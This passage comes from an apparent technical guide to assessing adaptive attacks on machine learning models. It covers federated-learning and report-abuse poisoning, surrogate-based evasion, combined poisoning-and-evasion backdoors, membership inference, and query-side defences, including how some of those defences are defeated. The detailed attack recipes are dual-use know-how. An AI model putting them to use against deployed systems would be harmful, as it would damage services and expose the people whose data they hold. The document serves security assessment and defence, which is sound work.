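Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, though a loss of 9 or 10 percentage points would be serious for many products. The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since the detailed results show losses of only about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. The claim of robustness is stronger for servers that use norm bounding, a simple defence that shrinks any update above a fixed size. With it, losses stayed at or below 1 point for realistic numbers of malicious clients.

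Much of the protection comes from how the server chooses clients. The experiments used 25 to 50 per round. If 0.01% of all clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. But the paper mentions that production systems may pick up to 5,000, in which case about 39% of rounds would include one. Without a limit on the size of updates, one malicious client can wreck the model in a single round, so the results for plain averaging may not hold for large rounds. Norm bounding is less vulnerable to this because the malicious share of the average stays the same as the number of clients per round grows.

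Client selection also restricts feedback. A phone receives the model being trained only when the server selects that phone. The app runs a different model, so querying the app reveals nothing about the current state of training. The data poisoner therefore gets no feedback and cannot adapt. If the server selects 50 clients per round, a model poisoner who controls 0.01% of all clients sees about one in every 200 versions of the model.

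The dispute is largely about which attacker to assume. The earlier attacks show what filters can withstand when an attacker controls a large share of the clients, and *Back to the Drawing Board* shows that a large consumer service is unlikely to face such an attacker. Its findings concern attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so they do not settle whether a few clients could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only on certain inputs.

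Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning ineffective in federations of up to 100 companies. They considered model poisoning unlikely there because companies maintain their systems professionally and sign contracts with each other. A company that joined in bad faith would still receive every version of the model.

### Abuse of reports and ratings

The clearest evidence of real-world poisoning comes from services that learn from their users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers could easily have checked the result by sending new spam to their own Gmail accounts. Bursztein gives no figures for how far the attempts moved the filter, so this evidence shows that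 attackers try poisoning at scale but not how well it works.

Other attackers use reports and ratings to harm someone else. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content, either to hide which content they are promoting or to get those people punished.

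These attacks may work without any model being retrained. If a service lowers an app's rank or hides a post as soon as enough complaints arrive, the attacker sees the effect within hours and knows whether to send more. If the service uses complaints only as training data, the attacker learns the effect later and with less certainty.

### Measuring damage, rounds and delay

An assessor can measure the damage against a control model that retrains on the same legitimate data at the same times, but without the poison:

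damage(p, k) = performance of the control after k rounds − performance of the poisoned model after k rounds

Here p is the attacker's share of the training data and k is the number of retraining rounds since the attack began. Without a control, the owner may not notice a small loss. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may believe 80% is the best available. For an attack on a single message or product, performance should be measured on that target, since overall accuracy may hardly change.

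The assessor should state what p is a share of, such as messages or words. In Nelson and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the messages was enough, but those messages contained most of the words. In federated learning, both the share of clients and the amount of data each one contributes matter. The assessor should also test several shares, because damage can begin suddenly, as it did between 14% and 16% in Kloft and Laskov's simulation.

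Researchers should also record damage after every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the model's highest accuracy during training with and without the attack. A model that did well at first and collapsed later would look almost undamaged by that measure.

To find out what feedback contributes, the assessor can run the attack twice with the same amount of poison, once planned entirely in advance and once adjusted after each new model. The running-mean detector shows how much the number of adjustments can matter. Suppose it keeps all history, starts with 1,000 points and retrains in batches, and the attacker supplies 1,718 new points in equal batches, each placed at the latest edge:

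| Retraining rounds | Shift of the mean | Time with weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 r | 1 week |
| 2 | 0.78 r | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 0.88 r | 4 weeks |
| 10 | 0.95 r | 10 weeks |
| After every point | 1.00 r | – |

Retraining less often makes the attack take longer, but it does not stop an attacker who needs only a small shift, because most of the gain comes from the first few adjustments. The delay worth recording is the time from planting the data to seeing its effect, including any time the owner waits before training on new data or releasing the new model. If this delay is three weeks instead of one, the ten-round attack takes 30 weeks instead of 10, which gives the owner more time to find the planted points.

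## Testing attacks that combine copying, evasion and poisoning

An attacker can use one attack to prepare another. A copy of a model lets the attacker practise evasion offline, and poisoning a model may reduce how much the attacker must disguise an input to evade it. But copying uses up queries, and planted data may expose the attacker, so an assessor should test whether each step helps the next.

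### Copying the toy filter before evading it

In the toy fraud filter, three reported confidences were enough to recover the exact formula, 2x1 + x2 − 6. The attacker wants to place the blocked order (4, 2) and can now find the nearest accepted order without contacting the shop. The shortest way to the boundary runs along the weights, (2, 1), so the attacker subtracts a multiple t of them and sets the score to zero:

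2(4 − 2t) + (2 − t) − 6 = 4 − 5t = 0

This gives t = 0.8 and the order (2.4, 1.2), at a distance of 1.79 from (4, 2). A fourth query confirms that the filter accepts it. The direct searches described earlier needed more queries and ended slightly further away:

| Feedback | Copy, calculate, confirm | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4 queries, distance 1.79 | 28 queries, distance 1.98 |
| Labels | about 21 queries, distance 1.79 | about 75 queries, distance 1.82 |

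The search takes 28 queries, in seven gradient steps of four queries each, if every estimate has the right signs. The advantage of copying grows with each further order, because an attacker with a copy needs only one more query, while an attacker without one needs a new search. The filter also accepted all three orders used for copying with scores, so they would not count as flagged queries.

This works so well because the attacker knows the boundary is a straight line. A copy of a more complicated model will be wrong in places, so an evasion that works on the copy may fail against the target.

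### Surrogates trained for evasion

Papernot and colleagues showed how to prepare evasions on an imperfect copy in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their attacker does not know the target's design and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the answers.
3. For each input, calculate in which direction the surrogate's output is changing, and create a new input a small step away in that direction.
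4. Query the target for the labels of the new inputs, add them to the training set, and go back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, work out evasions on the surrogate and send them to the target.

Step 3 queries the target on inputs where the surrogate's answer is changing. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains that the aim is to approximate the target's decision boundary rather than to maximize the surrogate's accuracy. Only the surrogate needs gradients, so the attack also works on targets that have none, such as decision trees.

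Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers hosted by three companies. According to the same review, the targets misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs at MetaMind, 88.94% at Google and 96.19% at Amazon. Another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds that the classifiers' task was recognising handwritten digits, which is easy to learn from few examples. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) note in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* that the method still needs many queries and has had limited success against complex targets.

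### Starting the search from a failed evasion

An evasion that fools the surrogate but not the target may still be close to one that works. Suya, Chi and colleagues therefore had their attacker try each evasion that fooled the surrogate once on the target. If it failed, the attacker queried the target to search for one that worked, starting from the failed image instead of the original. They gave the attacker ready-made surrogates for the same task, so their query counts leave out any queries needed to obtain one.

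With AutoZOOM, a score-based attack that estimates gradients, they got these results:

| Target | Candidates that worked at once | Queries per success, from the original | Queries per success, from the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| MNIST, robust | 3.1% | 50,102 | 49,776 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

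The query counts include queries on images where the attack failed. The first three attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted as a success in the attacks on the robust models.

Part of the saving in queries comes from candidates that worked immediately, but failed candidates also helped by giving the search a better starting point. On MNIST, searches that started from a failed candidate took 770 queries per success, compared with 3,248 when searches on the same kind of image started from the original. On ImageNet, hardly any candidates worked immediately, so most of the saving came from better starting points.

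The robust models had gone through *adversarial training*, in which the owner adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Ordinary surrogates were almost useless against them. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates against the robust CIFAR-10 model raised the share of candidates that worked at once from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving in queries from 3.8% to 20.5%. The same surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones against the ordinary model. An assessor who tests a robust model with poorly matched surrogates could therefore wrongly conclude that copying does not help the attacker.

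An attacker can also use surrogates to choose which inputs to attack first. Many attackers don't care which of their inputs get through, as long as some do. Suya, Chi and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 images and ranked them by how easily the surrogates could be fooled on each. Against the robust CIFAR-10 model, an attacker with ordinary surrogates found ten working evasions after about 20 queries, compared with about 101 when attacking the images in random order. The average number of queries per image therefore greatly overstates how many queries an attacker needs for each success if any of the images will do.

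### Dividing the queries between copying and attacking

If an attacker has to train the surrogate on the target's answers, each query used to improve the surrogate leaves one fewer for trying evasions. Papernot and colleagues' attacker trains the surrogate for a fixed number of rounds and then attacks. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) lets the attacker decide before each query whether to improve the surrogate or try an evasion.

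Their method treats the decision as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The attacker has two options, each of which uses one query:

- *Train* sends the target an ordinary input and adds the answer to the surrogate's training data. It counts as a success if the surrogate's accuracy in predicting the target's answers rises.
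- *Attack* sends an input that fools the surrogate. It counts as a success if it fools the target too.

For each option, the attacker counts successes S and failures F, starting both counts at 1. Before each query, the attacker draws a random number for each option from Beta(S, F) and chooses the option with the higher number. This distribution has mean S/(S + F) and narrows as the counts grow.

Suppose the attacker has tried each option ten times, with six successes for training and three for attacking. The distributions are then Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58, and Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33. The attacker will choose training about 90% of the time. The occasional attacks show whether the surrogate has become good enough. As further training brings smaller improvements, the attacker chooses to attack more often.

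Calzavara and colleagues tested this with label-only feedback and a budget of 1,000 queries, the first 100 of which went into an initial surrogate. The surrogate was a linear classifier, like the toy filter. They compared AMEBA with 15 attackers who each spent a fixed number of queries on training, from 100 to 800. Against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the results were:

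| Data set | Successful evasions, AMEBA | Successful evasions, best fixed split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam) | 395 | 245 | +61% |
| CodRNA (genetic data) | 411 | 290 | +42% |
| Wine Quality | 241 | 230 | +5% |

These figures are for the smaller of two permitted changes. With the larger one, AMEBA's lead on Spambase fell to 21%. In separate tests on handwritten digits, with 3,000 queries, it led by 22% to 40%. A real attacker would not know the best fixed split in advance, so AMEBA would be useful even if it only matched that split.

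But the comparison does not isolate the value of dividing queries well. The fixed-split attackers gave up on any message that did not fool their surrogate, while AMEBA put it back in the queue and tried again after more training. On Spambase, the best fixed-split attacker had 245 successes at a success rate of about 90%, so it sent only about 270 evasion attempts, whereas AMEBA sent about 500. When Calzavara and colleagues removed the queue, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed split against random forests and another type of tree model. Much of its advantage came from trying again with a better surrogate, which a simpler attacker could also do.

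### Using evasion attempts to improve the copy

Most of an evasion search takes place near the decision boundary. Active learning selects queries from the same region, so the labels collected during the search should also be useful for copying the model.

Suya, Chi and colleagues tested whether an attacker gets this benefit for free. They retrained the surrogates on the answers collected during the direct searches, then checked how many new candidates worked on the target at once:

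| Target and search method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| MNIST, natural evolution strategies | 60.6% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, natural evolution strategies | 65.6% | 33.4% |

In the full hybrid attack with AutoZOOM, retraining reduced the number of queries per success on MNIST from 282 to 194 but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 276 to 459. The researchers suspect that the CIFAR-10 searches produced too many near-copies of the same few images. They suggest mixing in ordinary images but did not test this. A surrogate evidently needs examples from many different parts of the boundary, not just examples near it.

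This experiment measured how well evasions transferred, but not fidelity, which is how often the surrogate and the target agree. The two measures may differ, so an assessor who wants to know whether evasion queries help an attacker copy a model should also measure fidelity.

### Planning poison on a surrogate

A surrogate also lets an attacker try out poisoned records without waiting for the target to retrain.

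In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) analysed the transfer of evasion and poisoning attacks within one mathematical framework. In both cases, the attacker solves an optimisation problem on the surrogate and hopes the solution also works on the target. They identified two main factors that affect transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Their experiments with a range of linear and nonlinear classifiers supported this for both attacks. Calzavara and colleagues drew on these results when they chose a simple linear surrogate, even against random forests.

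A copy that is good enough for evasion may still be a poor guide for planning poisoning. Suppose two shops use filters with the same boundary, but one trained its filter on 1,000 orders and the other on 100,000. A copy with that boundary would have perfect fidelity to both filters, but the same 100 planted orders would make up about 9% of the first shop's training data and 0.1% of the second's. To predict the effect of poisoning, the attacker also has to know or guess how much data the owner has and how the owner trains on it, which fidelity doesn't measure.

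### Changing the input and the model together

Poisoning can make evasion easier by bringing the boundary closer to the input. The toy filter would accept the unaltered order (4, 2) only if its offset moved from −6 to −10. If poisoning moves the offset only to −8, the attacker still has to alter the order, but by a distance of 0.89 instead of 1.79.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied how best to combine the two changes. Their attacker minimises

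loss + λ · (change to the input) + ν · (effect on other inputs)

where the loss is low when the model gives the wanted wrong answer, and λ and ν set how much each kind of side effect matters. Without any change to the model, this is ordinary evasion, and without any change to the input, it is poisoning. The attacker alternates between the two:

1. Hold the model fixed and improve the altered input.
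2. Hold the input fixed and retrain the model on the original data plus copies of that input with the wrong label.
3. Repeat until neither changes much, which usually took fewer than 20 rounds.

Their analysis explains why slightly disguising the target input can greatly reduce the damage that poisoning does to the model. They treat the poisoned boundary as a bulge that reaches just far enough to include the target input. If the attacker moves the input halfway to the original boundary, the bulge needs only half the height. The volume of a shallow bulge in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height to the power (d + 1)/2, so halving the height reduces the volume to about 35% of its original size in two dimensions and about 2% in ten. Fewer other inputs are then misclassified, so the owner is less likely to notice the poisoning.

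In one test on a skin-lesion classifier, the attacker could make only 20% of the input change that evasion alone would need and cause only 20% of the side effects of poisoning alone. The model's average confidence in the wrong answer the attacker wanted was about 0.25 when only the input was changed, about 0.4 when only the model was changed, and above 0.8 when both were. The attacks worked better together, but the combined attacker also used both allowances. Pang and colleagues test joint planning better by comparing their attack with TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack that designs the trigger and the model in separate steps. In the examples they single out, optimising both together raised the success rate by up to 39 percentage points on traffic signs and 36 on CIFAR-10.

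The combination also lets an attacker reduce the risk of being caught by one detector by accepting a higher risk from another. On a subset of ImageNet, as the attacker relied more on changing the input, the share of attacks caught by a detector of suspicious inputs rose from 17% to 53%, while the share caught by a detector of suspicious models fell from 63% to 44%. An owner who tests each detector only against the attack it was designed for would not learn how well it catches mixed attacks.

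These results depend on an attacker with far more access than the toy filter's customer has. Pang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the whole model and supplies it to the victim, for example as a free pretrained model, and therefore does not need to learn from the victim's answers. They left black-box attacks to future work, so the experiments do not show whether an outsider who can only plant data and send queries could achieve the same effect.

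### Poisoning to expose training data

Poisoning can also help with *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a certain person's clinic file, was in the training data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites two papers as evidence that poisoning can make models significantly more vulnerable to this attack.

A very simple fraud filter shows how this can work. Suppose it blocks an order if at least half of the most similar past orders were fraudulent. It has three similar orders on file, all legitimate, and may or may not also have a legitimate order by a certain customer. The filter accepts the order either way, so its answer reveals nothing. The attacker now plants similar orders that the shop records as fraudulent:

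| Planted orders | Fraudulent share without the customer's order | Fraudulent share with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3, accepted | 0 of 4, accepted |
| 1 | 1 of 4, accepted | 1 of 5, accepted |
| 3 | 3 of 6, blocked | 3 of 7, accepted |
| 10 | 10 of 13, blocked | 10 of 14, blocked |

An attacker who plants three orders can tell from a single label whether the customer's order is on file, but with one or ten planted orders the label is the same either way. An attacker who sees confidence scores can be less exact about the number of planted orders, because the shares differ in every row except the first.

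*Truth Serum*, by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), introduced attacks that plant mislabelled copies of a record in this way. *Chameleon*, by Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), adapts the idea to targets that return only labels by choosing the number of copies separately for each record. The attacker finds this number by training practice models, so most of the adjustment happens before they query the target.

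### When resisting evasion makes copying easier

Defences can also interact. Adversarial training changes a model's decision boundary and the probabilities it reports, and an attacker can use those probabilities to train a copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to extract.

They trained one ordinary classifier of house numbers and eight adversarially trained ones, which differed in how they altered the training images and how strongly. They then attacked each with Knockoff Nets, sending it unrelated photographs from ImageNet and training a copy with a different design on the answers. The fidelity of the copies was:

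| Queries | Ordinary model | Average of the eight robust models | Best copy of a robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 62.3% | 65.8% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| 50,000 | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.4% |

The robust models were easier to copy in almost every case, but the difference shrank as the query budget grew. At 50,000 queries, the copy of one robust model had slightly lower fidelity than the copy of the ordinary one. Khaled and colleagues report that, across all their tests, fidelity was up to 1.2 times as high for copies of robust models, but the average gain in the table is between 1.3 and 4.8 percentage points. The published results give identical figures for two of the robust models at both lower budgets, which may be a copying error. They include no measure of variation between runs.

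The copies of robust models were more resistant to evasion. This could help an attacker, since Suya, Chi and colleagues found that robust surrogates work much better against robust targets. But Khaled and colleagues did not test whether evasions prepared on their copies fooled the original models.

Adversarial training is still worth using because it made the models far more resistant to evasion. But an owner who tested a model against extraction before adversarial training should repeat the test afterwards, especially if a low query limit is meant to protect the model.

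### Do the attacks form a single approach?

Wang and Luan's *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* argues that researchers should stop studying attacks in isolation. It classifies attacks by whether they start from data or a model, and whether they target data or a model. For example, poisoning is a data-to-model attack, and extraction is a model-to-model attack. The paper describes these attacks as a closed loop in which one can enable the next.

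The mathematics supports part of this claim. Demontis and colleagues treat evasion and poisoning as versions of one optimisation problem, and Pang and colleagues combine them in a single formula. Neither framework includes extraction as a goal of its own. Extraction can supply the surrogate, but an attacker can also use a public model, as in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. The survey deliberately discusses classical evasion only briefly because others have covered it, so its scheme does not directly test how the three attacks fit together.

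The attacks can also interfere with each other. The survey cites a 2025 paper in which planting a backdoor made later extraction less effective. Even in the toy filter, successful poisoning moves the line and leaves the attacker's copy out of date, so the attacker must make more queries to build a new one.

The evidence is much better for pairs of attacks than for full chains. Papernot and colleagues combined copying with evasion, and Pang and colleagues combined poisoning with evasion, but neither experiment tested all three attacks on one target. Multiplying the success rates from such experiments would not give a valid estimate for a full chain, because the attackers had different access and faced different models.

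An assessor who is worried about a full chain can test it on a model that retrains, with the same total query budget in every run:

| Run | Copying | Poisoning | Evasion success (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 20% |
| 2 | yes | no | 45% |
| 3 | no | yes | 30% |
| 4 | yes | yes | 50% |

All queries used for copying, including those for any new copy after retraining, count towards the budget, and runs 3 and 4 use the same number of planted records. With these figures, the full chain beats evasion alone by 30 points. Copying adds 25 of those points, and poisoning adds only five for an attacker who already has a copy, so the owner would gain more by making the model harder to copy than by guarding the training data. If run 4 had reached 90%, preventing either copying or poisoning would remove much of the attacker's advantage.

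## Reducing what each answer reveals

Adaptive attacks rely on the target's responses, so its owner can try to reveal less in each one. The owner can return only a label, round the score, add random noise, report misleading probabilities, or make suspicious queries harder to submit. Each measure also affects honest users, who may need the information the owner withholds or distorts.

### Labels and rounded scores

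A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. An attacker needs ten bits, and therefore at least ten labels, to locate a boundary to within one part in 1,024. Halving the interval with each query achieves this minimum because both answers are equally likely each time. A label the attacker could have predicted with 99% certainty carries only about 0.08 bits, while a confidence score with two decimals carries up to 6.7.

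Returning only labels forces an attacker to send more queries. Copying the toy fraud filter took three queries with scores and about 20 with only labels, and Ilyas and colleagues' attack on an image classifier needed over 200 times as many queries without scores. But an attacker can still accumulate information over many queries, and the filter's owner can't withhold the labels too, because customers have to learn whether their orders went through.

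Labels can also be enough to make a good copy. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested the semi-supervised method on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.6% accurate. With 8,000 labels and an equal number of unlabelled pictures of the same kind, the attacker trained a copy that was 91.7% accurate.

Returning only labels also withholds useful information from honest users. A shop that buys fraud screening from another company may want its staff to check orders with a confidence near 0.5, but the staff can't identify those orders from labels alone.

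Rounding is a milder measure. If the toy filter rounds its confidence to one decimal, an attacker who cuts the order (4, 2) from $400 to $350 sees 1.0 both times, instead of 0.982 and 0.953. But the rounded value still jumps at known confidences. For example, it changes from 0.9 to 1.0 at a true confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The attacker can find a point at this jump by halving, as with the decision boundary. Three points from two different jumps give three equations for the filter's three numbers. This takes about 30 queries instead of three, and it also reveals the scale of the scores, which can't be learned from labels alone.

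### Noise and averaging

Suppose the toy filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every confidence it reports, and draws new noise for each query. An attacker can send the same order n times and average the answers. The variances of n independent errors add up to n · 0.1², so the standard deviation of their sum is 0.1 · √n. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the average:

0.1 / √n

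After 100 repeats, the noise falls to 0.01. The true confidences for the $400 and $350 orders differ by 0.029. With one noisy answer for each order, the attacker correctly identifies the less suspicious one about 58% of the time. With 100 answers for each, this rises to 98%.

If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many repeated queries to average it out, but an honest user who asks once gets the full error. If the filter also bases its decision on the noisy confidence, it will block about 31% of orders whose true confidence is 0.45.

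The owner can keep the attacker from averaging out the noise with exact repeats by computing the noise from the order and a secret key, so that the same order always gets the same noise. The attacker can then send 100 orders priced from $400.00 to $400.99. Each gets different noise, but their true confidences differ by less than 0.0004, so averaging the answers removes the noise almost as well as before. To prevent this, the owner would have to decide which orders are similar enough to share noise.

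### Noise in the input

Owners can also add noise to the input before the model processes it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a small amount neutralizes most query-based attacks and barely reduces accuracy.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue that such claims overestimate the protection that small noise gives, because an attacker can respond by making larger trial changes. The protection depends on the ratio of the owner's noise to the attacker's changes. Noise hides the effect of tiny changes on the score, but the effect of larger changes remains visible. On CIFAR-10, a gradient-estimating attack almost always succeeded when its changes were as large as the owner's noise. The attacker can't keep enlarging the changes, though, because large changes give a poor estimate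 of the gradient.

Averaging removes less of this noise. The averaged answers approach the model's mean score over many noisy versions of the image, which can differ from its score for the image itself. Qin and colleagues tested averaging with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries per image and measured how many attacks failed:

| Attack | Data | No averaging | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
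| Square Attack | CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square Attack | ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Natural evolution strategies | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Natural evolution strategies | ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Averaging the answers to repeated queries cut Square Attack's failures by more than half. It made natural evolution strategies slightly less effective on ImageNet, where the repeats used up queries that the attacker needed for further steps.

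The same amount of noise lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. When the attacker chose the best step size and number of repeats, Square Attack failed on only 10.1% of images. Combining larger noise with adversarial training raised the failure rate to 38.6% but lowered accuracy to about 58%. Most of that loss came from adversarial training, which alone reduced accuracy to 61.6%.

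### Scores that point the wrong way

Instead of blurring the scores, an owner can make them misleading. Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed such a defence in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022). It leaves the label alone and changes the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, which attacks such as Square Attack try to reduce. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the formula for its first version:

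reported margin = 2τ · ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

Here L is the true margin, τ is a constant, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, the defence reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who makes progress by reducing the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change.

An attacker who knows about the defence can simply look for rising margins. The defence's designers therefore added a second version, in which the reported margin follows the true one in some stretches and reverses it in others. Fu and colleagues beat this version by following one direction until the search got stuck and then switching to the other. They gave Square Attack 2,500 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how many the model still classified correctly:

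| Search | No defence | Input noise | First version | Second version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepts worse results | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The figures for input noise may be too favourable, since none of Fu and colleagues' search tactics averaged repeated answers.

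Dashed Line Defense is their own proposal. It switches between two rules, one that preserves the direction of a change and one that reverses it, so that neither search direction stays reliable. With their settings, it reports a true margin of 5 as either 5.3 or 0.3. For true margins between 0 and 6, the first rule gives only values above 1.8 and the second only values below 1.8. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore tell which rule applied and recover the true margin: (5.3 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 5 and (1.8 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 5. Their tests did not include this attack, so the high figures in the last column apply only to attackers who don't decode the margins.

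Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks. An attacker who distrusts the scores can ignore them, so any defence that distorts scores but keeps labels correct protects against this attacker no better than returning labels alone. Distorted scores can waste the time of an attacker who trusts them, but they also mislead honest users.

### Probabilities that mislead a copy

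Orekondy and colleagues introduced Prediction Poisoning in 2020 to prevent attackers from copying a model. According to *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), it alters the reported probabilities so that they push the attacker's model in a direction as far as possible from the right one.

A made-up example with three classes shows how this works. In ordinary training, the push on a model's raw scores is the target probabilities minus the model's own. Suppose the copy currently predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3):

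| Answer used for training | Push on the copy | Angle to the honest push |
|---|---|---|
| Honest probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) | 0° |
| Altered probabilities (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | (0.1, −0.25, 0.15) | 77° |
| Label only (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, −0.3, −0.3) | 11° |

Training on the altered answer raises the copy's score for the third class, which should go down. But the first class still has the highest probability, so the attacker can train on the label alone, which in this example works almost as well as training on the unaltered answer.

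*Black-Box Dissector* tested a label-only copying attack against Prediction Poisoning and presents the attack as able to evade that defence. The protected CIFAR-10 classifier kept its accuracy of 91.56% at the milder of two defence settings but fell to 89.45% at the stronger one. A later defence, in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), disturbs the copy's training more than Prediction Poisoning does. If it leaves the top label correct, an attacker can try a label-only attack against it too.

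### Puzzles before answers

Calibrated proof of work leaves the answers unchanged but makes suspicious users do more computing to get them. Before a user can read an answer, their computer must find a suffix that, when added to a given text, produces a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) starting with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, about 1,000 for 10 zeros and a million for 20, while the owner can check the solution with one calculation.

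Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty of each user's puzzles by estimating how much that user has learned. The owner trains 50 or 250 "teacher" models on the training data and measures how much they agree on each query. The less they agree, the more the answer is assumed to reveal. The puzzles get exponentially harder as the estimated total revealed to a user moves away from the total expected for an honest user.

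On CIFAR-10, this had the following effect:

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary pictures | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Knockoff Nets, unrelated pictures | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| Copier with artificial inputs | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2.95 million s | 87.2% |
| Semi-supervised copier | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

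The defence made the Knockoff Nets attack take about 160 times as long, but the attack that produced the best copy of the model took only 24% longer. That attack sent the same kind of pictures as an honest user would, so the puzzles the defence set for it stayed easy.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested a defence-aware attacker who chose the queries that seemed least revealing. This made the puzzles easier, but in most cases it also made the copy less accurate. An attacker could also split the queries among many accounts to keep each account's total low. The researchers suggest charging for each query separately to prevent this, but left that for future work. The defence would also make honest users with slow computers wait longer than attackers with fast ones.

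### Noise that grows with use

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, likewise adjust the defence to each account's history. They protect graph neural networks, models for data arranged as a network, such as research papers linked by their authors. The owner divides the training network into communities of closely connected items and tracks the share t of communities that an account's queries have covered. For models that return probabilities, the defence swaps the predicted class with a random one with probability

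ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − 2t)))

This gives 0.03% when an account has covered a tenth of the communities, 50% at half, and 99.97% at nine tenths. The idea is that an honest user usually needs answers about one part of the network, while someone copying the model needs answers from all over it.

On a network of papers in three classes, one type of target model had an accuracy of 90.0%. The defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%, little better than guessing, while users who stayed within one community still got accuracies of 87.3% to 88.7%. Fixed noise did not stop the copying without also harming honest users. A small amount left the copy's accuracy at 87.5%, and a large amount reduced it to 36.3% but also reduced the honest user's accuracy to 37.0%.

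Xu and colleagues then let the attacker average repeated answers. Averaging up to 200 repeats hardly improved the copy, but averaging 1,000 did. Even with 2,000 repeats, a copy of a model that returns embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each item) was about 14% less accurate than one made from an undefended model. Repeating the query for each of the attacker's 226 items 2,000 times would take 452,000 queries. The researchers suggest adding the same noise whenever a query is repeated, but this would not solve the near-duplicate problem.

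Averaging can't help once the answers no longer depend on the correct class. With three classes and a swap on nearly every query, each class comes back about a third of the time. An attacker would do better to avoid reaching that point. An attacker who knew the communities and sent most queries to a single community made a copy with 55.2% accuracy from embeddings, compared with 32.0% for one without that knowledge and 87.3% without the defence. The attacker could also use several accounts, which Xu and colleagues try to prevent by checking identities and changing the form of the embeddings for each account.

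### Text that makes a poor teacher

The owner of a language model can't limit its output to a label, because users want the text. Antidistillation sampling instead changes which words the model chooses, so that its text is less useful for training a copy. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, call the protected model the teacher and the copy the student. Since the owner doesn't know the student, the method uses a stand-in called a proxy:

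1. Calculate which change in the proxy's parameters would make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. Make a second version of the proxy with a small change in that direction.
3. For each possible next token, compare how likely the two versions are to choose it.
4. Make the teacher more likely to choose tokens that the worsened version favours.

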